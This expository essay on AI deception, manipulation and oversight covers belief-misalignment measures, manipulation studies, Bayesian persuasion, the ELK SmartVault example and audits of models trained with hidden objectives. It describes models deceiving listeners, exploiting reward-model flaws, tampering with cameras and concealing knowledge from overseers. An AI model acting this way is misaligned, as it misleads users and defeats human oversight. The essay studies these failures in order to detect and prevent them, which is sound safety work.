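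The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. A user must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so she values the better setting at 4. Suppose she chooses it with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in value she perceives. With the summary, she gets 4σ(4) ≈ 3.93 on average. With the manual, she gets ½[1σ(1) + 7σ(7)] ≈ 3.86, because she chooses wrongly more often when she knows the difference is only 1. The assistant should therefore show her the summary.

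### Measuring belief misalignment

A language model's conversations have no obvious belief matrix. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead track a listener's beliefs about a short list of facts, such as the features of a house for sale. Let φ be the list of true values, each 0 or 1, and let bₜ be the listener's probabilities after the speaker's t-th statement. After n statements, *belief misalignment* is

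(1/n) ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all the facts. It is positive if the conversation has moved the listener away from the truth, and negative if it has moved her closer.

They used four tasks, in which a speaker

- persuades a buyer to view a house,
- gives nutrition advice,
- asks for a donation to charity,
- or bargains over a set of items.

Language models played both the speaker and a trusting listener, and another model supplied the listener's beliefs at each stage. Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues. The table compares their ratings with five automatic measures.

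| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | how far beliefs move away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | how far beliefs move in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | share of statements that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | share of statements that a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | a model's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

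Both measures based on beliefs did better than the three based on statements. The evidence that belief misalignment does better than deceptive regret is less convincing. With 60 dialogues, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret also does not take the truth into account.

Belief misalignment can also reward a message that carries no information, a flaw it shares with Hussein's bounded measure of information flow. The table shows belief misalignment for the earlier product adviser, where Alice again thinks the adviser misses about one fault in five.

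| Protocol | Average belief misalignment (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Silence | 0 |
| Honest report | −0.28 |
| Always "fine" | −0.09 |
| Inverted report | 0.67 |

By this measure, an adviser who always says "fine" helps Alice more than one who says nothing. Most products are fine, so making her overconfident usually moves her closer to the truth. A system trained to reduce belief misalignment could therefore learn to give reassurance that is usually, but not always, correct.

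Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, all several generations old by late 2026. When the models weren't instructed to deceive, their scores averaged 0.41 after rescaling to a range of 0 to 1. The meaning of this average depends on which rescaled value represents no change in belief, and it isn't the share of statements that were deceptive. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to follow instructions reduced its score for nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13. The same kind of tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score for selling a house from 0.20 to 0.67.

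They then trained the smaller Llama model on the house task, with belief misalignment as a penalty.

| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning cut misalignment by about 78%. The task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in performance. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward. Asking for honesty was unreliable, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75 for misalignment.

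Neither the measure nor the training used any human's beliefs. The annotators rated how deceptive the speaker seemed, so we can't tell from their ratings whether real listeners would have believed what the simulated ones did. Training against a simulated listener also recreates Lang and colleagues' problem. If a statement would mislead people but doesn't mislead the simulated listener, training can favour it.

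### Real people, hidden incentives

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured belief change in 1,035 people from the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants then exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. Across six conditions, Shen and colleagues randomly varied whether GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive (such as selling something), a benign one or none, and whether it could use the participant's personal profile.

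Across all conditions, ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. But the median change was close to zero, and the standardised effect size (Cohen's d) was about 0.15, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Some of the movement may come from people placing the slider a little differently the second time. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same results, with an average movement of 15.8 points and an effect size of 0.17.

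Automatic detectors of manipulative or deceptive language barely predicted how far someone's rating would move. A model's score for the adviser's truthfulness had a correlation of 0.004 with the size of the change. The most predictive existing measure, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Shen and colleagues conclude that detecting manipulative language and predicting its effect on a person are different tasks.

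They also asked four language models to read each conversation and the participant's first rating, and to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, but the models' errors were about as large as those from always predicting no change, which would be wrong by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points, DeepSeek V3.1 by 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 15.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 16.6. Giving the models the participants' personality scores and other details made little difference. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to distrust a simulated listener until someone has compared it with real ones.

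The study measured how much participants' beliefs changed, but not whether those beliefs were wrong. We can't calculate belief misalignment for a statement such as "AI can provide emotional support", because it has no agreed truth value. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so Shen and colleagues don't know whether the changes lasted.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested a defence with 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat window labelled the adviser's tactics, explained how they might work and named the incentive behind them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the adviser's objective than those of participants who saw no labels. In terms of the earlier model, the labels add runs with a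 biased adviser to the set of runs that people consider possible.

The result may depend heavily on the adviser being subtle. In an early trial with 12 people, the adviser was so pushy that participants recognised its intentions by themselves and had little reason to read the labels, so Smith and colleagues toned it down for the main experiment. In that experiment, participants who saw labels also thought the adviser less reliable and its advice more biased. Their distrust was justified, because every adviser had a harmful objective. But without a comparison group who received labels alongside good advice, we can't tell whether the labels helped people judge the adviser or just made them trust it less.

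## Can manipulation be defined by what a human knows?

An adviser can change what Alice does without giving her a false belief, for example by making her feel guilty. A definition of manipulation therefore needs to describe other people's influence over her as well as what she learns. Computer security already describes influence using *integrity*, the counterpart of secrecy. Integrity requires that untrusted inputs not affect trusted data, just as secrecy requires that secret inputs not affect what the public sees.

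### Influence as the mirror image of knowledge

Askarov and Myers modelled *attacker impact* on attacker knowledge, the set of starting memories that could have led to what an attacker has seen. In their model, an attacker can insert code at certain places in a program. This code can change untrusted variables but not trusted ones. Each choice of code is an *attack*. The *trusted events* are assignments to trusted variables and the end of the program. If program c starts in memory m and the trusted events t₁, …, tₙ occur, the attacker's impact is

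p(t₁ … tₙ) = { a : c, starting in m under attack a, produces t₁ … tₙ }.

This is the set of attacks that would have had the same effect. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker, because more of the attacker's other options would have changed the result.

Suppose the attacker can set an untrusted number u to any value from 0 to 3, and sets it to 3. The table shows three one-line programs that set a trusted variable t.

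| Program | Value of t | Choices of u that give t the same value |
|---|---|---|
| t := 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| t := (u > 1) | true | 2, 3 |
| t := u | 3 | 3 |

The same three sets appeared in the example of gradual release, where they contained the values of a secret that Alice couldn't exclude. They reappear here because someone who knows the program and its starting memory, and sees only t, can rule out every choice of u except those in the last column. So the attacker has no impact exactly when the attacker's choice stays secret from someone who sees only the trusted data.

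If Alice's decision is the trusted data and the adviser's words are untrusted, a ban on impact rules out all useful advice, as noninterference did. Askarov and Myers allow exceptions through a command called "endorse", the counterpart of "declassify". When they check a program, they ignore attacks that would have given an endorse command a different value. The program "t := u" fails their test, but "t := endorse(u)" passes, because the only attack they still consider sets u to 3.

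The attacker must not control whether the endorsement happens. "If u₁ then t := endorse(u₂)" fails because the attacker can use u₁ to decide whether t changes. A program can also make endorsement depend on a check, such as accepting a new password only from someone who enters the old one.

Like declassification, endorsement marks where influence may enter but not whether the influence is good. Also, the programmer endorses the input, whereas we would want a person who receives advice to decide for herself whether to let it affect her. She can hardly do that if she doesn't know that someone is trying to influence her, or why.

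### Adding information and losing it

Influence can do two kinds of damage, which Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure separately. *Contamination* measures how much someone who sees only the trusted inputs and outputs can find out about the untrusted inputs:

C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in).

Here I is mutual information, U_in is the untrusted input, and T_in and T_out are the trusted input and output. If we replace "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public", we get a standard measure of how much a program leaks.

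*Suppression* is the amount of information about the correct output that fails to reach the user. If the program should simply pass on its trusted input, this is

H(T_in | T_out),

the uncertainty about the input that remains, on average, once the user has seen the output. Suppose t is a trusted bit, u is an untrusted bit and n is random noise, with both values of each bit equally likely.

| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
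|---|---|---|
| Output t and u side by side | 1 bit | 0 |
| Output t ⊕ n | 0 | 1 bit |
| Output t ⊕ u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An adviser who reports a product's condition accurately and then adds a sales pitch contaminates the report without suppressing the condition. One who always says "fine" suppresses the condition completely. But an adviser who inverts every report suppresses nothing, because Clarkson and Schneider assume that the user can undo any known transformation. The operator K has the same limitation. Clarkson and Schneider also adapt the earlier measure based on beliefs, which allows the user to be wrong.

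They prove that if a program turns trusted secrets into trusted public outputs and has no public inputs, leakage and suppression always add up to the information in the secret. Any information the program keeps secret is therefore also lost to someone who ought to know it. Yet suppression has no useful counterpart in secrecy, because knowing that a program fails to produce the correct public output doesn't help us determine whether it hides its secrets.

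Chothia, Novakovic and Singh later extended a software tool to calculate these measures for programs in a small language. But none of the measures distinguishes manipulation from other influence. Contamination, for example, is the same whether untrusted information reaches Alice openly or secretly.

### Influence that a person does not know about

The knowledge-based proposal is that influence is manipulative if the person influenced doesn't know about it or doesn't know its aim. It comes from an account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who treat manipulation as *hidden influence*. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on their account, manipulators influence someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly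 in being covert. If Alice doesn't know that somebody is influencing her, she can't consent to it and may not resist it, which undermines her autonomy.

We can try to write the proposal in terms of K. Let φ be "the adviser chose its words to earn a commission". The adviser's influence then counts as manipulative unless both K_Alice φ holds and Alice knows about the influence.

This definition fails in the most obvious case, where the adviser earns a secret commission in every run of the system. φ is then true at every point, so Alice knows it, and the commission never counts as secret. The modeller has to add runs in which the adviser has no commission, so that Alice knows about the commission only if something she has seen reveals it. Alternatively, we can replace K with B and require that Alice correctly believe φ. Whether she believes φ depends on the runs she considers possible, so this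 requirement is closer to what "hidden" normally means.

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation need not be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take this objection seriously, although they call the view that manipulation is hidden influence the most influential in the field. They give guilt trips as a classic example of manipulation that need not be hidden. Suppose the adviser tells Alice that it has spent all afternoon helping her and will be in trouble if she leaves without buying. She may see exactly what it is doing and why, and still buy the product.

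A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that part of the influence is still hidden. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, under which a person may be unaware of

- the attempt to influence her,
- how the influence works,
- or its effects on her decisions, values and beliefs.

Alice may notice a guilt trip and still not know how it works or how much it affects her. In the early trial by Smith and colleagues, one participant felt that the adviser was pushing but "didn't know how" until the tactics were labeled. But few people know exactly how a good argument changed their mind, so a definition that requires this knowledge would also classify most honest persuasion as manipulation.

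One could also concede that guilt trips aren't hidden, but call them something else. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Hidden influence might be a good account of trickery, and guilt trips might be a form of pressure instead. The definition would then hold, but a rule against hidden influence would need a separate clause for pressure.

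Franklin and colleagues accept covertness as a proxy for manipulation because they expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average, but they warn that the proxy is sometimes wrong.

### Covertness and three other criteria

Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one of four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ.

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing the person increase the system's reward in training? |
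| Intent | Does the system act as though it had planned the change to achieve some objective? |
| Covertness | How far is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? |
| Harm | Does the system's action leave the person worse off? |

Only covertness is directly about what the person knows. The others matter because they can separate cases that covertness treats alike.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase its reward. For example, a recommender system designed to maximise clicks over a long period has an incentive to make its users' behaviour more predictable. But a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and an untrained one could in principle manipulate somebody by chance. Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. They warn that describing a system as having intent doesn't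 imply that it has a mind or excuse its designers. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone without intending to manipulate, but must intend some result and be reckless about how to achieve it.

Harm is harder to use in a definition because some hidden influence seems beneficial. If people are registered as organ donors unless they opt out, many more end up on the register, mostly because changing a default takes effort. One could call this a helpful nudge, or object that it replaces people's deliberation. A definition based on covertness would count it as manipulation if people didn't notice the default, but one based on harm might not.

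Covertness is also hard to measure. We could ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but they may be mistaken about how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of the system as a proxy. By that standard, nearly all influence from today's AI systems is somewhat covert, since even their designers don't fully understand them.

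### A prosecutor with nothing to hide

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example from economics in which nothing is hidden. A prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict a defendant. They agree that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is guilty with probability at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5, both verdicts give her the same expected score, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor gets 1 point for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

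The prosecutor can design any investigation he likes, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the design. His best design always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant. For an innocent one, it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, we would expect the following:

| Result | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
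|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | convict |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 | 0 | acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty. No investigation could get the prosecutor a higher conviction rate. The judge's probabilities of guilt after the different results must average 0.3, and she convicts only when her probability is at least 0.5. If she convicts with probability q, then 0.5q ≤ 0.3, so q is at most 0.6.

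There is a good case that this isn't manipulation. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation. Of the defendants she thinks are guilty with probability 0.5, exactly half are. She gains about 0.28 bits of information on average, so by the measures of deception, she isn't deceived. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and focuses on people who, like the judge, understand where the information comes from and respond to it rationally.

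On the other side, the prosecutor chose this investigation only because it would get convictions. He worked backwards from the judge's threshold for conviction and left out exactly the information that would have made her acquit 30 innocent defendants. She gets 70% of verdicts right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. A full investigation would have let her get them all right. So whether she is harmed depends on which alternative we compare this with. Those 30 defendants are clearly worse off than under either alternative.

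Suppose the judge lacks this knowledge and wrongly believes that every investigation is perfectly accurate. The prosecutor can then use one that always gives the result "guilty".

| Investigation | Does the judge understand it? | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 70 |
| Fully informative | yes | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best design | yes | 60 | 70 |
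| Always "guilty" | no | 100 | 30 |

Knowing the design protects the judge from the worst outcome and ensures that the investigation doesn't make her verdicts less accurate on average, but it doesn't give her the information she needs. It therefore seems better to call the last row manipulation and the third row a failure to investigate properly, as long as we don't conclude that the third is acceptable. The results also depend on the judge's standard of proof. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the same argument would limit convictions to 0.3/0.9, or one third, and only about 3 of the 33 people convicted would be innocent.

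An economist's LessWrong post, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, connects this model to worries about persuasive AI. What the expert communicates depends on how their payoff curves as the listener's belief changes. Suppose the prosecutor's payoff were the square of the judge's probability of guilt instead of one point per conviction. He would average 0.09 with no investigation, 0.15 with the design above and 0.3 with a full investigation, so he would reveal everything. But this depends on the judge being rational. If he could make her overconfident by other means, he would get even more by convincing her that everyone was guilty.

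### Pressure, selective truths and changed preferences

A condition on what a person knows rules out only influence she doesn't know about. Whether that is enough to protect her depends on how much the influence relies on her ignorance.

Selective truths rely on it heavily. Suppose, as before, that Alice thinks a product is faulty with probability 0.2. A good product passes every test, while a faulty one passes each test half the time, independently of the others. The adviser runs ten tests and truthfully mentions one that the product passed. If Alice thinks this was the only test, her probability of a fault falls to

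0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

If she knows that the adviser ran ten tests and would mention a pass whenever there was one, she learns almost nothing from hearing about a pass, because a faulty product nearly always passes at least once. Her probability stays very close to 0.2. Knowing how the adviser selects its evidence removes her false confidence, but, like the judge, she still can't recover the missing information. The other nine results would almost settle whether the product is faulty, since a faulty product passes all ten tests less than once in a thousand times.

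Open emotional pressure depends less on ignorance, since Alice can know that the adviser is trying to make her feel guilty and still feel guilty. The research that Smith and colleagues drew on to design their labels found that disclosure sometimes makes people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, or lets them recognise manipulation without changing what they do. Their own labels greatly reduced belief change, so knowledge can weaken such pressure. But if Alice knows everything about the pressure and still gives in, the condition gives us no grounds to object.

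To exclude these cases, we would need to say what is wrong with the pressure itself. It may be wrong because it bypasses rational deliberation. Kenton and colleagues include this in their definition, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, but acknowledge that the definition also covers a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions. Appeals to guilt aren't always objectionable either. If Alice has forgotten a promise, a reminder may make her feel guilty for good reason. We have to judge whether her guilt fits the facts, and her knowledge of the adviser's aim doesn't settle that.

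Changes of preference cause a deeper problem, because a preference isn't true or false in the way a belief is. If we treat Alice's preferences as part of her local state in the runs framework, she always knows what she currently prefers, however she came to prefer it. With perfect recall, she also knows what she used to prefer. A condition on knowledge could then only add the requirement that she know what caused the change.

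For example, a video service might earn money whenever Alice clicks. She likes cooking and politics equally, so it often guesses wrong about what she wants to see. Over several months, it shows her politics videos that gradually make her lose interest in cooking, and then its guesses are nearly always right. The condition excludes this if the service did it secretly, but allows it if the service told her at the start and she kept watching. By the end she may approve of the change, but she is now judging it by the preferences the service gave her.

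The service can also change her without planning to. Franklin and colleagues point out that a system that learns people's preferences adapts what it shows them, which changes their behaviour and in turn their preferences. They criticised the European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the EU AI Act for covering only distortions of behaviour. A system could change somebody's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when the connection is hard to see.

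To object to the change itself, we need something to compare it with. Alice's original preferences are a poor standard, because people change anyway and often for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how her preferences would have shifted without the recommender. A designer could also set a numerical limit on how much the system's choices alter her preferences across counterfactual runs. Neither approach depends on what Alice knows, so we can use either to object to a change of preference even when the service has told her all about it.

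## What would a human overseer have to know about an AI system?

Since a rule against deception permits silence, we need a separate requirement to make sure that Alice hears about a fault. We can state one by turning secrecy round. Let H be a human overseer and let Φ be a set of facts that matter to her. An AI system meets the *disclosure condition* if, at every point and for every fact φ in Φ,

K_AI φ ⇒ F K_H φ,

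where F again means "now or at some later time". So whenever the AI knows one of these facts, the human eventually knows it too.

Each fact in Φ needs to specify a time. "The safe is locked" may be true when the AI learns it but false by the time the human could hear about it, and the human can't know something that is false. "The safe was locked at noon" avoids this problem because it stays true. In practice, F ("eventually") also needs a deadline, such as the moment when the human has to make a decision, because otherwise the human can learn the fact too late.

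Requiring only that the AI not maintain total secrecy would be much too weak, because a single exception breaks total secrecy. If the AI inspects 1,000 products and tells Alice about one, its findings are no longer totally secret from her, but she knows nothing about the other 999. If they both have clocks, total secrecy fails even when the AI tells her nothing.

Putting every fact into Φ would also be useless, because Alice could not read them all. If an AI recorded a million facts a day and Alice spent one second on each, she would need about 278 hours to read a day's worth. Yet by the definition of K, she would know them all as soon as the file arrived. Her side of the condition therefore needs something like algorithmic knowledge, which counts only what she can work out.

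A better choice of Φ includes the facts that would change the overseer's decision. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use much the same test in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They want an AI to reveal facts that people can't see on a video but that would change their opinion of what they saw, such as tampering with the camera. This is difficult because somebody has to choose Φ before knowing what the AI will discover.

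An AI also meets the condition automatically if it hasn't looked for the relevant information. An adviser who never inspects products knows of no faults to disclose, so we may need to require inspections as well.

### When does a neural network know something?

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large collection of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The intermediate results are its *activations*. If we put all of these into the network's local state, then under K the network knows everything they determine, including facts that it can't use or report. Under K, every agent also knows every mathematical truth, so any network would know whether White can force a win in chess, which nobody has worked out.

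K also overstates what the human knows. If the developers keep a copy of the weights and a log of all the activations, the AI's local state is part of theirs. By the definition of K, they then know everything the AI knows, and the disclosure condition holds for any Φ, even though they may have no idea what the network is doing.

We could instead infer what an AI system knows from its behaviour. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* describes several ways to do this. We can watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the position. But if we assume it is trying to play like a human, we will infer different beliefs from the same moves.

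Another way is to ask how the program's behaviour depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for the number 97, and would have returned 0 if 97 had not been prime, then it seems to know that 97 is prime. But this requires us to make sense of a world in which 97 is not prime, and Christiano isn't sure that we can. It would also miss any information that a network holds but never acts on.

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple program that reads a fact from the network's activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful program could work out the fact for itself. A powerful image classifier, for example, can tell from the pixels of a photograph that it shows a cat, but this doesn't mean that the photograph knows it. Christiano similarly requires that any method of ascribing beliefs not do the difficult computation itself.

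Finding a fact in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Christiano and colleagues therefore combine evidence from inside the network with evidence from its behaviour. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they give a list of signs that a network knows a fact, including these:

- some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact,
- the network performs better because of this,
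- on the input in question, its output would have scored worse if the fact had been otherwise,
- it understands how people talk about facts of this kind.

They don't claim that knowledge requires all of these signs, or that the signs guarantee it. They leave the final decision to human judgement, and argue that the failures found so far are too clear for the definition to matter.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, set this dispute aside and focus on what AI systems do. On the view they favour, a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. Reliable tracking seems enough for the disclosure condition too, because if an AI reliably detects faults and doesn't mention one, Alice loses just as much whether or not we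 call its internal state a belief.

### Overseers who know what their agents know

An overseer who trains an AI by rewarding its actions needs to know what the AI knows, or she may reward the wrong actions. Christiano calls this problem *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who gives an agent A the reward B(y) for an action y, and wants A to maximise the action's true value, U(y). This works if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict when the reward will be too high or too low. The action that A expects to earn the most reward is then also the one it expects to have the most value.

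An overseer can be cleverer than A and still misjudge its work, because she may not know how A produced it. Suppose A has to paint an original picture but copies an obscure one that it saw in training. The overseer may be better than A at painting and reasoning, but she doesn't recognise the copy and gives it 9 out of 10, although she would give A's best original work only 6. The copy deserves 0 as an original picture, so A can predict that her score will be nine points too high.

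The overseer could refuse to reward any action she doesn't understand. But an agent may learn from experience that an action works long before anyone can explain why, and she would have to do without such actions. If she instead rewards whatever seems to have worked, the agent can again be rewarded for actions that only appear to work.

Christiano hoped that a large team of people, or a person judging a debate between AI systems, could understand anything that a given program understands. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he tries to make this idea precise. He writes that he has no idea how to define knowledge, so he compares sets of beliefs instead.

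Let 𝔼₁ be the overseer's expectations, 𝔼₂ the agent's and 𝔼 our own. From our point of view, the overseer's beliefs *dominate* the agent's if

𝔼[X | ψ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | ψ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property ψ of the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what the two of them believe, we still go by the overseer. Suppose she thinks a product is faulty with probability 0.2, and the agent thinks the probability is 0.9. If hearing both numbers would raise our own estimate above 0.2, then we think the agent has noticed something that she missed, and dominance fails.

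No overseer could meet the seemingly simpler requirement that its estimate of every quantity be more accurate than the agent's, because learning something true can make some estimates less accurate. In the earlier example, a true statement about the coin made Alice less confident of a true fact about Bob's bit.

A method of oversight is *universal* if, for any program, a version of the method dominates every set of beliefs that we could reasonably ascribe to that program. Ideally, this version would need only slightly more computing power than the program. This standard is demanding. For example, if a program simulates a room atom by atom, we could ascribe to it many kinds of beliefs about the people in the room, and the overseer would have to recover those beliefs from the simulated atoms.

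With a universal method, we would not expect an agent to fool its overseer. If the agent believed that some bad action would look good to her, her beliefs would dominate this one, and she would take it into account when setting the reward. But the guarantee depends on our own beliefs, because the definition uses our expectation 𝔼. Christiano points out that a company's engineers could believe that their AI serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, disagree.

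### Translating or imitating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* takes the more direct approach of asking the AI. In its main example, an AI system called SmartVault guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system's *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the plan with the best-looking video.

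The plan that looks best on camera may be one that tampers with the camera. Lang and colleagues found the same problem with hidden error messages. But if the predictor forecasts that tampering will make the camera show a diamond, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

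The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases.

- The *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and puts them into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
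- The *human simulator* works out what the video will show, and then what a person would believe after watching it.

If a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The direct translator meets the disclosure condition for the questions people ask, at least if they believe its answers. The human simulator only tells people what they would have thought without it. If people make any mistakes when labelling the training cases, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes.

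Penalising reporters that are complicated or slow might not favour the direct translator, because the predictor may describe the world in far more detail than people do, and translating all of this could be harder than imitating a person. Rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable might not work either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator could vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick from the situations that a person would consider possible.

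A cleverer test is to look for strange correlations. Suppose SmartVault usually has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this effect, which people don't know about. With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that the two are very unlikely to have happened together. The two reporters therefore give the following answers, on average.

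| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The human simulator's answers make tampering and a successful defence appear to prevent each other. We could penalise a reporter whose answers show such a correlation. But a more elaborate human simulator could search for these correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues think this might still take less computation than translating honestly.

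Under one proposal, an AI system has to answer only questions that people already understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number from 1 to 10, and he says "7" because a tiny machine in his brain influenced one of his neurons. "It was random" would be an acceptable explanation, since Alice has no better one in mind. But if a machine made him say that the capital of France is Paris, "I learned it at school" would be plainly wrong. In the disclosure condition, Φ would then contain only facts that the human has the concepts to ask about.

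### Getting models to reveal what they withhold

Experiments on language models have tested whether we can recover knowledge that a model doesn't report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared in the question, then used probes to look for the correct answers in the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, with performance measured by how reliably a score ranks true statements above false ones. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%.

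In a later paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could send the model messages but couldn't examine its weights or training data, failed to find it.

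Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model adapted its answers to the user's gender but claimed not to know it. Writing the first few words of the model's reply and letting it continue was among the most effective ways to expose such secrets.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, so they could check whether a method had found them. With SmartVault, nobody would know the right answer. Developers can also look for withheld knowledge in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, but this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

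### What would it do in other circumstances?

Most of the facts so far have been about the world, such as where the diamond is. An overseer also needs to know what the AI would do in situations that haven't come up, which depends on its protocol. SmartVault might answer every question about the diamond completely and correctly while the owner is at home, but let a thief in if she went abroad. As long as she stays at home, she can't learn this from its answers about the diamond.

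Watching the AI may not settle the question either. Suppose there are 20 kinds of situation, and in each kind the AI either always obeys or always disobeys. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, possible protocols. If the overseer has seen it obey in 19 kinds, she has ruled out all but two, so its protocol is not secret from her in the earlier sense. But the remaining two differ in the one kind of situation she has never seen, which may be the one that matters most.

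We could add facts about the protocol to Φ, but the AI can disclose only what it knows. By the definition of K, it knows exactly how it would behave, because its weights determine its output for every input. In practice, the AI may be unable to predict what it would do in a situation unlike any it has met before. If we ask, it may give a wrong answer without hiding anything. An honest reporter would have to say that it didn't know, and the overseer would have to run more tests.

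### When being informed is not enough

An overseer can miss subtle manipulation even if her AI answers all her questions. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, somebody watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer, and five years later decides to devote herself to making paperclips. She could ask an honest AI about every step and find nothing that looked wrong to her.

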